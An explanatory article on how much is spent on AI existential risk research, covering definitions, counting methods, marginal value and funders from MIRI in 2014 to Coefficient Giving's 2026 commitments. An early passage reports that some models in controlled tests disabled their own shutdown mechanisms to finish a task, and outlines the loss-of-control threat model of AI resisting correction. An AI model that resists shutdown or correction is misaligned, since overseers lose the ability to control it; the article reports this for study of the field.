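# How much is spent on AI existential risk research, and how to judge whether it is enough

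## What counts as AI risk research, and what it means to call it underfunded

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Philanthropists, AI companies and governments fund research to reduce this risk, and many people in the field think they spend far too little. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of this research. Its appeal to donors, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), describes the effort as "profoundly underfunded". Whether that is right depends on which research one counts and what one means by "underfunded".

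The most common version of the worry about AI starts from commercial incentives. A system that can pursue a goal over weeks or months is worth more than one that answers single questions, so companies will probably build such systems, yet developers cannot reliably control which goals a system picks up in training. Whatever its goal, a system can usually pursue it better by staying switched on, resisting changes to its aims and gathering money and computing power. A capable enough system might therefore successfully resist the people who try to correct it. *Loss of control*, a problem profile by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides the case into five claims. Four concern the danger itself, and a reader can accept them all but still doubt the fifth, that work on the problem is "neglected and tractable". The evidence for the danger is also incomplete. Some models in controlled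 tests have disabled their own shutdown mechanisms to finish a task, but in May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of systems trying to undermine human control.

### Where the research begins and ends

AI risk research is technical, strategic and policy research whose stated aim is to reduce existential risk from AI. Testing whether a model will deceive its overseers is one example. Near-term AI ethics deals with harms that existing systems already cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and includes checking a lending algorithm for racial bias. Capability research improves what AI systems can do, for example by training a model to write better code.

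The label "AI safety" doesn't exactly fit any of these. Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* treats existential safety as an extreme special case of AI safety, which also includes the safety of self-driving cars. According to *Alignment and safety, part one*, the narrower term "AI existential safety" caught on because some researchers wanted to resist the dilution of "AI safety".

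Published research shows how wide the label "AI safety" has become. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, drawn from an earlier survey and the output of about 35 organisations and individual researchers. Words for catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and unfamiliar inputs distinguished the safety papers from the ethics papers, which were marked by words for injustice, disparity and legal recourse. But the risks the safety papers discussed most often were poor modelling choices, overfitting to particular datasets and faulty benchmarks. Anyone who builds an AI product faces these problems, so a total for "AI safety" spending that included all such work would be much larger than spending on preventing extinction.

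Bias auditing, such as testing whether software that predicts reoffending discriminates by race, lies on the boundary between AI risk research and AI ethics. The *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants in the field, excludes such work unless it is part of a coherent plan for applying the results to existential risk. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University includes it because its analysts wanted a broad definition for tracking research papers. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it belongs to AI safety, as does any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They say the boundary matters because it shapes research priorities and determines which experts politicians hear. Readers who accept their definition may still want a separate figure for research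 on extinction risk, because the argument for funding more of that research depends on how little is spent on it now.

A project's stated aim is also an imperfect guide to its effect. Critch scored fairness research 6 out of 10 for its helpfulness to existential safety. He reasoned that it shows companies can meet public demands on their technology, which makes later, larger demands easier to impose. He gave only 1 out of 10 to preference learning, the study of how machines can infer what people want, although many researchers pursue it to make AI safe. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, but they show how much an expert sympathetic to existential safety work can disagree with the usual classification.

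Interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour, is hard to separate from capability research. It might expose a dangerous goal before a company releases a model. It also helps engineers find faults and improve their products faster, and Critch expected companies to take it up for that reason. Researchers' motives don't settle how to classify it either, because many of them simply want to understand how networks work, as a commenter on *Defining alignment research* points out. The Future of Life Institute counts interpretability research only "to the extent that" it helps show whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe in new situations.

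Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to test the boundary with data. They gave each of a few dozen chat models a single capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and then measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. MT-Bench, a common measure of how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability, while the capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its "alignment" score rise and count the expense as safety spending. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than capability, not whether it is worth measuring.

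Verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, is on the boundary between AI risk research and the rest of computer science. Coefficient Giving has supported one verification startup, Theorem, as a safeguard against AI risk. Theorem develops ways to prove AI-written code correct. An engineer who applies similar methods to aircraft controls would not appear in any count of AI risk research, though the engineer's proofs might be just as useful to that research.

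### Four choices behind every total

The biggest choice behind a funding total is whose work to count. In a 2017 count for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Sebastian Farquhar included projects that described themselves as AI safety work or that people in the field pointed out to him. He left out mainstream work on verification and transparency because its relevance was hard to judge and its budgets were hard to find. The scope changes the total even for one funder in one year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a platform that channels donations to projects, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at $409 million, of which $324 million came from its main AI fund and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $351 million for the same year, covering technical safety,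 security and the training of new researchers.

Anyone compiling a total must also decide whether to count a dollar when someone pledges it, grants it or spends it. By September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, of which AI safety is one. It had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reports that Manifund cites. Any of these figures could be reported as what the foundation "gave". Grants that run for several years raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Counting by date of commitment puts all of it in one year, while counting by date of spending puts roughly $35 million in each.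 Farquhar counted money in the year the work was done. For one round of grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015, he assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

Spending by company teams is hard to count because firms seldom publish what they spend on safety. Manifund's bulletin covers grantmakers, so it omits salaries and computing inside AI companies. Farquhar included company teams, at roughly $300,000 per researcher with overheads and computing, and they made up about a quarter of his total for 2016. He also noted that this method can distort the trend, because when a researcher leaves a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI, the estimated cost rises about tenfold even though the research may not change.

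Regranting can also lead to the same dollar being counted twice. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and Manifund's table lists both organisations. Manifund warns of such overlaps but thinks they are too small to change the overall picture. The error grows if one adds recipients' figures to funders' figures. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to a research nonprofit from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others, and those funders' own totals may already include the money. The remedy is to count money at only one point in the chain, either the original donor or the organisation that does the work.

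### Total, average and marginal value

Even a reliable spending total does not show what more money would achieve. The marginal value of a cause is the good that the next dollar does, as opposed to the average good per dollar so far. In the invented example below, benefits are measured in dollars' worth of good to society.

| Cause | Yearly spending | Total benefit | Average per dollar | Next dollar |
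|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | $40 million | $4 | $0.50 |
| B | $500 million | $5 billion | $10 | $3 |
| C | $500 million | $4.5 billion | $9 | $8 |

Cause B has done the most good in total and on average, but a donor should still give the next dollar to C, where it would do $8 worth of good, compared with $3 in B. Perhaps B's best projects already have all the money they can use, while C still has good projects that need funding. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* explains that marginal value is below the average when returns diminish and above it when they increase. According to *EA Concept*, the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends charities based on how much good additional donations would do.

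### Three meanings of "underfunded"

People who call a cause underfunded may mean that it gets less money than other causes. They may mean that it gets less than the socially optimal amount, at which one more dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of benefit. Or they may mean that the next dollar would do more good there than in any alternative. The word "neglected" is also ambiguous. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* observes that some writers use it for a cause with few resources and others for a cause with fewer than it should have.

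The table shows that these can differ. Cause A gets a fiftieth of what the others get, but its next dollar returns only 50 cents, so society already spends too much on it. Cause B gets as much as any cause in the table and is still below its optimum, because its next dollar returns $3, but a donor would do better to give to C. If the next dollar instead returned 30 cents in B and 80 cents in C, all three causes would be past their optimum. C would still be the best choice for money that had to go to one of them, even though it gets no less than the other two.

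Coefficient Giving draws on all three meanings in its appeal. It estimates that philanthropic funding for climate change was about 20 times that for AI safety, which is a comparison of amounts. It calls AI safety underfunded relative to the scale of the risks, which is a claim about the right amount. And it says it can usually offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funder. That last claim is about the next dollar, but it only compares AI safety grants with each other, so it could be true even if they all did less good per dollar than malaria nets.

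A field can also need more money in the long run but be unable to use it now. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal by Coefficient Giving staff, reports critical gaps in the field that have drawn no good applications, and too few staff to find people to fill them. Someone could therefore think society should eventually spend ten times as much, yet expect an extra dollar today to achieve little.

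### The argument in premises

The case for giving more to AI risk research uses "underfunded" in the sense that concerns the next dollar. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Little money goes to AI risk research.
2. The stakes are high: the risk is large enough, and the loss bad enough, that even a small reduction is worth a great deal.
3. More money for the research would lower the risk.
4. Returns diminish, so that each further dollar achieves less than the one before.
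5. Therefore the next dollar for AI risk research does unusually much good.

Supporting the first premise requires spending figures that are dated and state the four counting choices. The date matters because the sums have changed so much. Farquhar estimated the whole field's spending at $6.6 million in 2016, while Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

Estimating the stakes requires a probability of catastrophe and a value for what it would destroy. Forecasts, expert surveys and experiments on current systems provide evidence about the probability. The value is partly a moral question, especially whether to count people who do not yet exist. The economist Charles Jones has built a cost-benefit model that can leave them out.

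The third premise is causal, so a list of what grantees produced is not enough to establish it. One must also show that the work would not have happened anyway, that it reduces the danger, and that it does not speed up dangerous capabilities enough to cancel the benefit. 80,000 Hours itself lists two relevant objections, that companies might solve the problem as a normal part of making AI useful, and that the problem might be too hard for any feasible effort to solve.

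Evidence for diminishing returns would come from the projects themselves, for instance from comparing the best proposals that funders rejected with those they accepted. The assumption of diminishing returns fails when a project needs a large sum before it produces anything. For example, a laboratory might have to buy computers before it can run its first experiment.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires a comparison with other fields. Diminishing returns imply that a dollar does more in AI risk research now than it would after the field had grown, but not that it does more than a dollar in some other field. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that diminishing returns alone cannot guarantee that neglected causes offer more at the margin, because a cause can be both small and unproductive from the start. The ITN framework, which ranks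 causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, uses a formula intended to make this comparison. Any such comparison needs an estimate of what the same dollar would do elsewhere, such as against malaria or climate change.

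## Private funding up to 2017

In 2014 two organisations did almost all AI risk research, and together they spent less than $2 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on mathematical problems in designing safe AI systems. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, focused on strategic questions about advanced technology. By 2016 companies, universities and a large philanthropic funder had joined them, and by the best available count yearly spending had nearly quadrupled.

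### The first donors

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI's official purpose until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, so some of its early work might count as capability research today. From 2006 to 2012 it also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, which earned money from ticket sales. MIRI's budgets before 2013 are therefore a poor guide to how much funding AI risk research received.

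Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became a MIRI donor between 2004 and 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists all-time totals of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The totals cover different periods, since Thiel stopped giving in 2015 and Tallinn's total runs to April 2026.

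MIRI raised about $1.66 million in the twelve months from March 2013, according to its *2013 in Review* (2014). Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the company Ripple, gave nearly a third of this in a single gift of the cryptocurrency XRP, which MIRI valued at $525,000. Thiel gave $250,000 and Tallinn $100,000. Other individuals and their employers gave $690,000, and most of the rest came as donated services or goods. MIRI had begun applying for institutional grants late in 2013 but had not yet received any.

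MIRI hoped to raise $1.7 million in the following year. Its *2014 review* (2015) reports that it took in $1,237,557 in 2014. According to the review, McCaleb's gift had let the research programme grow sooner than planned, but the programme still grew less in 2014 than MIRI's director had wanted, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruitment efforts. MIRI's 2014 tax filing, reproduced by Civic Intelligence, shows revenue of $1,127,845 and a surplus of $180,058, so MIRI spent about $950,000.

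Contributions to MIRI rose by 28% in 2015, to $1,584,109, even though Thiel had stopped giving. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) attributes the increase to new funders, including an anonymous donor who gave $219,000 and the Future of Life Institute, which gave $166,943. MIRI's research team grew from three people to six that year.

The Future of Humanity Institute's early budget is less certain. Sebastian Farquhar estimated its relevant spending at $0.8 million a year in 2014 and 2015, based on a conversation rather than published accounts. The institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports £1.4 million in new pledges and about 24 people, including support staff and associates. Neither number gives the yearly cost of its AI work. The institute also studied biotechnology and general questions about humanity's future, and one donor had offered to fund a philosopher's salary for five years to help set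 up a separate institute for effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good.

### Musk's gift and the 2015 grant round

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, nearly six times what the whole field had spent the year before. The gift followed a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter that many leading AI researchers signed. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) reported that most of the money was for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics.

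The Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) records that about 300 applicants asked for a total of roughly $100 million. Expert reviewers invited roughly the best quarter of them to submit full proposals. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners and awards of about $7 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) explains that the institute kept the programme's remaining $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.

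Sources give different figures for even this one round. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, but the individual grants it lists add up to $6.70 million. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page now gives $6.5 million. The largest grant on the itemised list was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy, which Oxford ran jointly with Cambridge. Thirty-two research projects shared $4.76 million, in amounts from $20,000 to $342,727. The largest of these went to Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, to study how machines can share human values. The remaining $449,000 went to four conference and education grants.

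### Open Philanthropy's first grants

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and helped to pay for the same round. Its staff reviewed the first applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that the good proposals would cost more than the $6 million available from Musk for the round.

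According to Open Philanthropy's account of its grant, the terms of Musk's gift also made it hard to fund short projects. The Future of Life Institute had to pay out $2 million in each of three years, and most applicants wanted an equal sum every year. If the institute chose a project lasting only one or two years, it would have money left over in a later year that it could not spend earlier. Open Philanthropy's grant of $1,186,000, which Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates to August 2015, covered the shortfall and made room for shorter projects.

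Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. It adds that the Future of Life Institute might have kept some of them anyway by giving the others less. Open Philanthropy also thought that eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely to have done similar work without the round, and it had become more worried that some academics were describing their existing research as AI safety. So part of the $6.70 million probably paid for work that would have happened anyway, although a spending count includes all of it.

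Open Philanthropy also gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 for general support. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, despite its "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had found the work so hard to judge that it arranged a special review of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best.

### Farquhar's count

The most detailed estimate of the field's early spending is Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). If only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the share from its list of projects. His published figures are below, in millions of dollars.

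| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, academic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, company | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | not estimated |
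| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |

The 2014 column contains only MIRI, at $0.95 million, and the Future of Humanity Institute, at $0.80 million. MIRI's figure matches its tax filing. MIRI and company researchers each added $0.70 million in 2015, nearly all of that year's growth. Academic projects contributed most to the growth in 2016, and the Future of Life Institute had paid for almost all of them.

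For the company teams, Farquhar asked researchers inside and outside the firms how much time people there spent on the subject. He counted each full-time researcher as $300,000 a year, so the $1.60 million for 2016 represents the equivalent of just over five full-time researchers: a little more than three at Google DeepMind, one and a half at OpenAI and half of one at Google Brain. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because Farquhar thought most of the three or four full-time researchers on its team at the end of 2016 had only just arrived.

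He assumed that recipients of the Future of Life Institute's grants spent 37% of the money in 2016, so a three-year grant of $200,000 adds $74,000 to that year's total. He based his spending schedule on aggregate data and allowed for the months that money takes to pass through a university's administration. He treated the Oxford and Cambridge strategy centre separately, assigning it $0.13 million in 2015 and $0.50 million in each of 2016 and 2017.

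Some of the published numbers are inconsistent, though this does not affect the totals. Farquhar's figures for individual projects suggest that he accidentally swapped the rows for ethics and outreach. The ethics projects add up to $1.10 million for 2017, mostly because of new centres at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon University, while the outreach projects add up to only $0.16 million. Farquhar also writes that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table shows growth of 61%.

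The forecast for 2017 is $9.09 million in the table but $10.5 million in the accompanying chart. Most of the difference comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Farquhar had no 2017 budget for it and left it out of the table, but in the chart he assumed it would spend $1 million. He does not account for the other $0.4 million or so. The chart also exaggerates growth, because the 2016 total includes only $40,000 for the center, from its Future of Life Institute grant, although it had spent $920,000 on all its work in 2015. Forecast growth for 2017 is 39% in the table and 60% in the chart.

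Farquhar called both forecasts very loose guesses. They left out the Future of Life Institute's next round and a planned centre under the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They also did not include Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which came later in 2017.

### How the total changes under other assumptions

The date assigned to the Future of Life Institute's grants matters most. Farquhar included 34 of the 37. He left out three, on autonomous weapons, legal liability for automated systems and the future of work, presumably because he excluded near-term policy. The 34 grants were worth $6.38 million, of which he placed about $2.3 million in 2016. Moving all of it to the year of the announcement gives the result below, in millions of dollars, shown with two other variations.

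| Assumption | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's own | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Future of Life Institute grants counted when announced | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Company researchers at $250,000 a year | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Company researchers at $60,000 a year | 2.7 | 5.3 |

If the Future of Life Institute's grant round is counted in full in 2015, when it was announced, the field's funding appears to fall by more than half in 2016 instead of doubling. The fall isn't real, since the same researchers were still working in 2016 on money they had won the year before. A consistent count by announcement would also include the full value of multi-year grants to the academic centres that opened in 2016, which would raise that year's figure. Counting money when it is paid gives a different result. The institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, and 89% of it went to grant recipients as first instalments. If those payments are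 counted in 2015, that year's total is nearly $6 million.

Farquhar's method is the best of these for measuring how much research was going on, because it tracks the work being done. A donor in late 2015 who wanted to know whether the field still needed money had more reason to look at commitments, because the recipients already had funding for the next year or longer, and a count of past spending would not have shown it.

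The 2016 total does not depend heavily on the assumed cost of a company researcher. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and a budget of $1.75 million, or $250,000 per fellow including support staff, offices and events. At that rate the 2016 total falls by only about 4%. Many three-year projects in the Future of Life Institute's grant round cost much less, around $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy found this surprisingly cheap, since it would expect a single graduate student to cost more. At $60,000 per company researcher, the 2016 total falls by a fifth, to $5.3 million, but spending still roughly doubles between 2015 and 2016.

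Including mainstream work on verification could change the total far more. Farquhar counted some verification projects because the Future of Life Institute funded them. For example, Alex Aiken of Stanford University received $100,813 to build software with formal proofs that its reasoning obeys the laws of probability, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. If Aiken had done the same work with an ordinary computer science grant, Farquhar would not have counted it.

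He gives no budget for the excluded work, so nobody can recalculate the total from his data. But one grant gives a rough sense of scale. Carnegie Mellon's André Platzer received $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute for faster verification of AI-controlled machines, or about $67,000 a year if he spent it evenly over three years. A hundred outside projects of that size would have doubled the field's 2016 spending. Whether such projects belong in the total depends on how much they would help with existential risk.

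Double counting, by contrast, inflates the 2016 total, but only by about $0.11 million. Farquhar lists MIRI's whole budget and then, on separate lines, two Future of Life Institute grants that MIRI administered. One went to AI Impacts, a small forecasting project whose head puts the grant at $49,310 (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

### How much more the field could have used

In May 2016 Evan Gaensbauer, writing for effective altruists, estimated the field's "room for more funding", the most money it could put to good use in a year, at $10 million to $25 million for 2016. *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (Gaensbauer, 2016) bases this range on the needs of organisations on a map of the field that Andrew Critch had drawn in 2015. MIRI planned to spend about $1.8 million a year but had described how it could have used up to $6 million in 2015. Staff at Oxford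 and Cambridge had told Gaensbauer that most of their grants were for research alone, so they needed private donations for operations. He also believed that the Future of Life Institute could easily have awarded more than twice as much as it did.

Gaensbauer did not show how these needs add up to his range, and he called it uncertain. He thought it was, if anything, too low, because new projects kept appearing outside Critch's map. He had heard people suggest that the right amount was around a trillion dollars, but he dismissed that figure because nobody had a plan for spending even $100 million a year.

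A reader objected to his claim about the Future of Life Institute, arguing that Open Philanthropy had added enough money to pay for the grants it considered worth making and would have added more if it had seen more of them. Open Philanthropy's account largely supports this. It meant its contribution to cover every proposal that the review panel had ranked among the strongest, and its staff had found fewer very strong proposals than the Future of Life Institute had led them to expect.

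The same account also suggests that the applications received in 2015 understated how much money researchers could have used. The Future of Life Institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this pressure on budgets might have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, and might partly explain why the winners included little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. Larger grants might have attracted better proposals.

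One of Gaensbauer's examples, if right, is enough to reach the lower end of his range. If MIRI had spent $6 million in 2016 instead of $1.75 million, Farquhar's total would have risen from $6.56 million to $10.8 million. Late that year, MIRI (2016) still called itself "fairly funding-constrained" and said that winter donations would strongly affect its hiring. But room for more funding depends on whether an organization would use the money well, as well as on whether it is willing to spend it, and Open Philanthropy had doubts about the research that MIRI wanted to expand. A donor who shared those doubts would have needed to find other projects for most of the extra money, and Gaensbauer did not estimate how much those projects could use.

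## Private funding from 2018 to 2026

Farquhar forecast that the whole field would spend about $9 million in 2017. By 2025 grantmakers alone were giving more than $500 million a year, and Coefficient Giving planned to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Part of this growth appears only because the estimates for different years cover different work and different funders.

### From 2018 to 2024

80,000 Hours estimated that people and funds connected with effective altruism spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. For 2020, it estimated that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, a category that includes policy work as well as research.

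In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation with a nominal value of $665 million, over ten times that estimate for 2020. The institute's grants have been far smaller. According to Manifund, it made eight in 2025, worth $7.08 million. If the donation were counted in the year the institute received it, the field's funding would be higher for 2021 than for 2025.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, set up its Future Fund in February 2022. By August the fund had awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety projects, including $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to the mathematician Lionel Levine at Cornell University for alignment theory. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November and the fund closed. Many grantees had to return money received after 11 August, and FTX may never have paid some of the earlier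 grants, so $32 million could be too high. Effective altruist causes as a whole lost several hundred million dollars a year that people had expected FTX to provide.

Open Philanthropy made about $46 million in AI safety grants in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $30 million. In 2024 the main funders' grants totalled $111 million, based on public records and estimates for funders that had not yet reported. Open Philanthropy supplied $63.6 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million and OpenAI $9.9 million in grants to outside researchers. Another $10 million came from the US National Science Foundation, a government agency, so private funders gave about $101 million. That figure excludes spending on company safety teams and most academic work.

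Coefficient Giving now says it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and training, more than two and a half times the $63.6 million in the public records. The wider scope of its figure probably explains much of the gap. Slow publication probably explains some of the rest, since Coefficient Giving keeps adding back-dated grants to its database. It also seems to re-date or reclassify grants. Manifund saw the 2025 total for one Coefficient Giving fund drop from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks.

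Comparing the $111 million for 2024 with a total for 2025 would therefore exaggerate the growth. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder, and its own figures are a better guide because their scope stays the same. Its commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are expected to reach $1 billion or more in 2026.

### Who gave what in 2025 and 2026

As of 1 November 2026, Manifund's bulletin has the fullest list of grantmakers. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars, with the five smallest grantmakers grouped together and a total for each column.

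| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in hiring material, since removed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Its main grant round |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its upper limit for all its causes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
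| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate from partial announcements |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Various |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The 2025 column is more reliable, but it has errors in both directions. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, so some of its $60 million may also appear under another funder. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, has no entry for 2025, although it distributed over $30 million in its first 18 months. The bulletin also uses the funders' definition of "AI safety", which includes policy work, training and events, so spending on research alone would be lower.

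Several of the 2026 figures are targets or upper limits. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to $100m" across all its interests, including animal welfare. Astralis's advertisement described money it planned to "mobilize", which could mean raising it this year and granting it next year. If both gave half of what the table shows, and the OpenAI Foundation gave only the $130 million in grants it was finalising in June, the total would fall to about $1.63 billion, which is still almost three times the 2025 total.

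Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the 2025 total, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts the organisation's giving to all causes in 2025 at over $1 billion. Other donors supplied more than $200 million of that, according to Tuna in a conversation published by Stanford PACS. Moskovitz also funds other entries in the table. He provided $29 million of the grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, nearly as much as Tallinn, and is one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which evaluators recommend grants to several donors at once. The field therefore depends more on a few people than a list of thirteen grantmakers suggests.

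### What the $1 billion consists of

Coefficient Giving's figure of over $1 billion for 2026 counts commitments, some of which will pay for several years of work. In August it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that will work on rigorous alignment methods under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, received $68 million for three years, or about $23 million a year.

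Outsiders can trace only about half of the billion dollars. At the start of November, Coefficient Giving's database listed $287 million for 2026 in the two funds that Manifund counts. It omitted the grant to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding. Adding those three grants brings the total to about $527 million. The rest consists of grants that Coefficient Giving had not yet published or not yet made.

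In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. This is easily confused with the first $1 billion, but none of it is for AI. GiveWell explains in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that the money is for programmes that save and improve lives, chosen for their cost-effectiveness. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has said that the organisation is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. The two commitments alone add up to that much, without counting the $150 million it has given to biosecurity this year or its grants for farm animals, so the $2 billion must be either rounded or counted on a different basis.

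### Other counts of the same money

Manifund has also built a public database, Trace. *Announcing Trace* gives a total of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. This is broadly consistent with the bulletin, whose totals for 2025 and 2026 add up to $2.4 billion, although Trace's records ran only to August 2026. The two sources are hardly independent, since one organisation compiled both from many of the same records. Some of Trace's figures are also guesses. It lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as giving $47 million in total but itemises only 9% of that. AI assigned most of the labels that sort grants by cause, and Manifund warns that some may be wrong.

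Critics of the field have also counted its funding. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, to argue that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that she found a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. By October 2026 her map of the field showed $2.879 billion.

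Weiss-Blatt's later total is within 3% of Trace's, but that does not confirm Trace's figure. Her map combines past grants with projections of future giving and with transfers between organisations, which can count the same dollar twice. She also set out to map political influence, so groups that campaign for a moratorium on advanced AI belong in her count, though a count of research would leave them out.

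The Bull Moose Project, an American political group, gives a far higher figure. It reported that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's account of this report deceptive. The $5.9 billion is more than twice what Trace has found from all funders since 2003, and Coefficient Giving's grants for every cause, including global health and animal welfare, have totaled only about $8 billion since 2014. The Bull Moose Project probably counted a lot of money that had nothing to do with AI.

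### Company safety teams

None of these totals includes what AI companies pay their own safety researchers. Multiplying the number of researchers by their salaries, then doubling the result to cover overheads and computing, gives an estimate of about $32 million for 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This assumes 10 to 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, 5 to 20 each at DeepMind and OpenAI, and 5 to 15 at the smaller company Conjecture.

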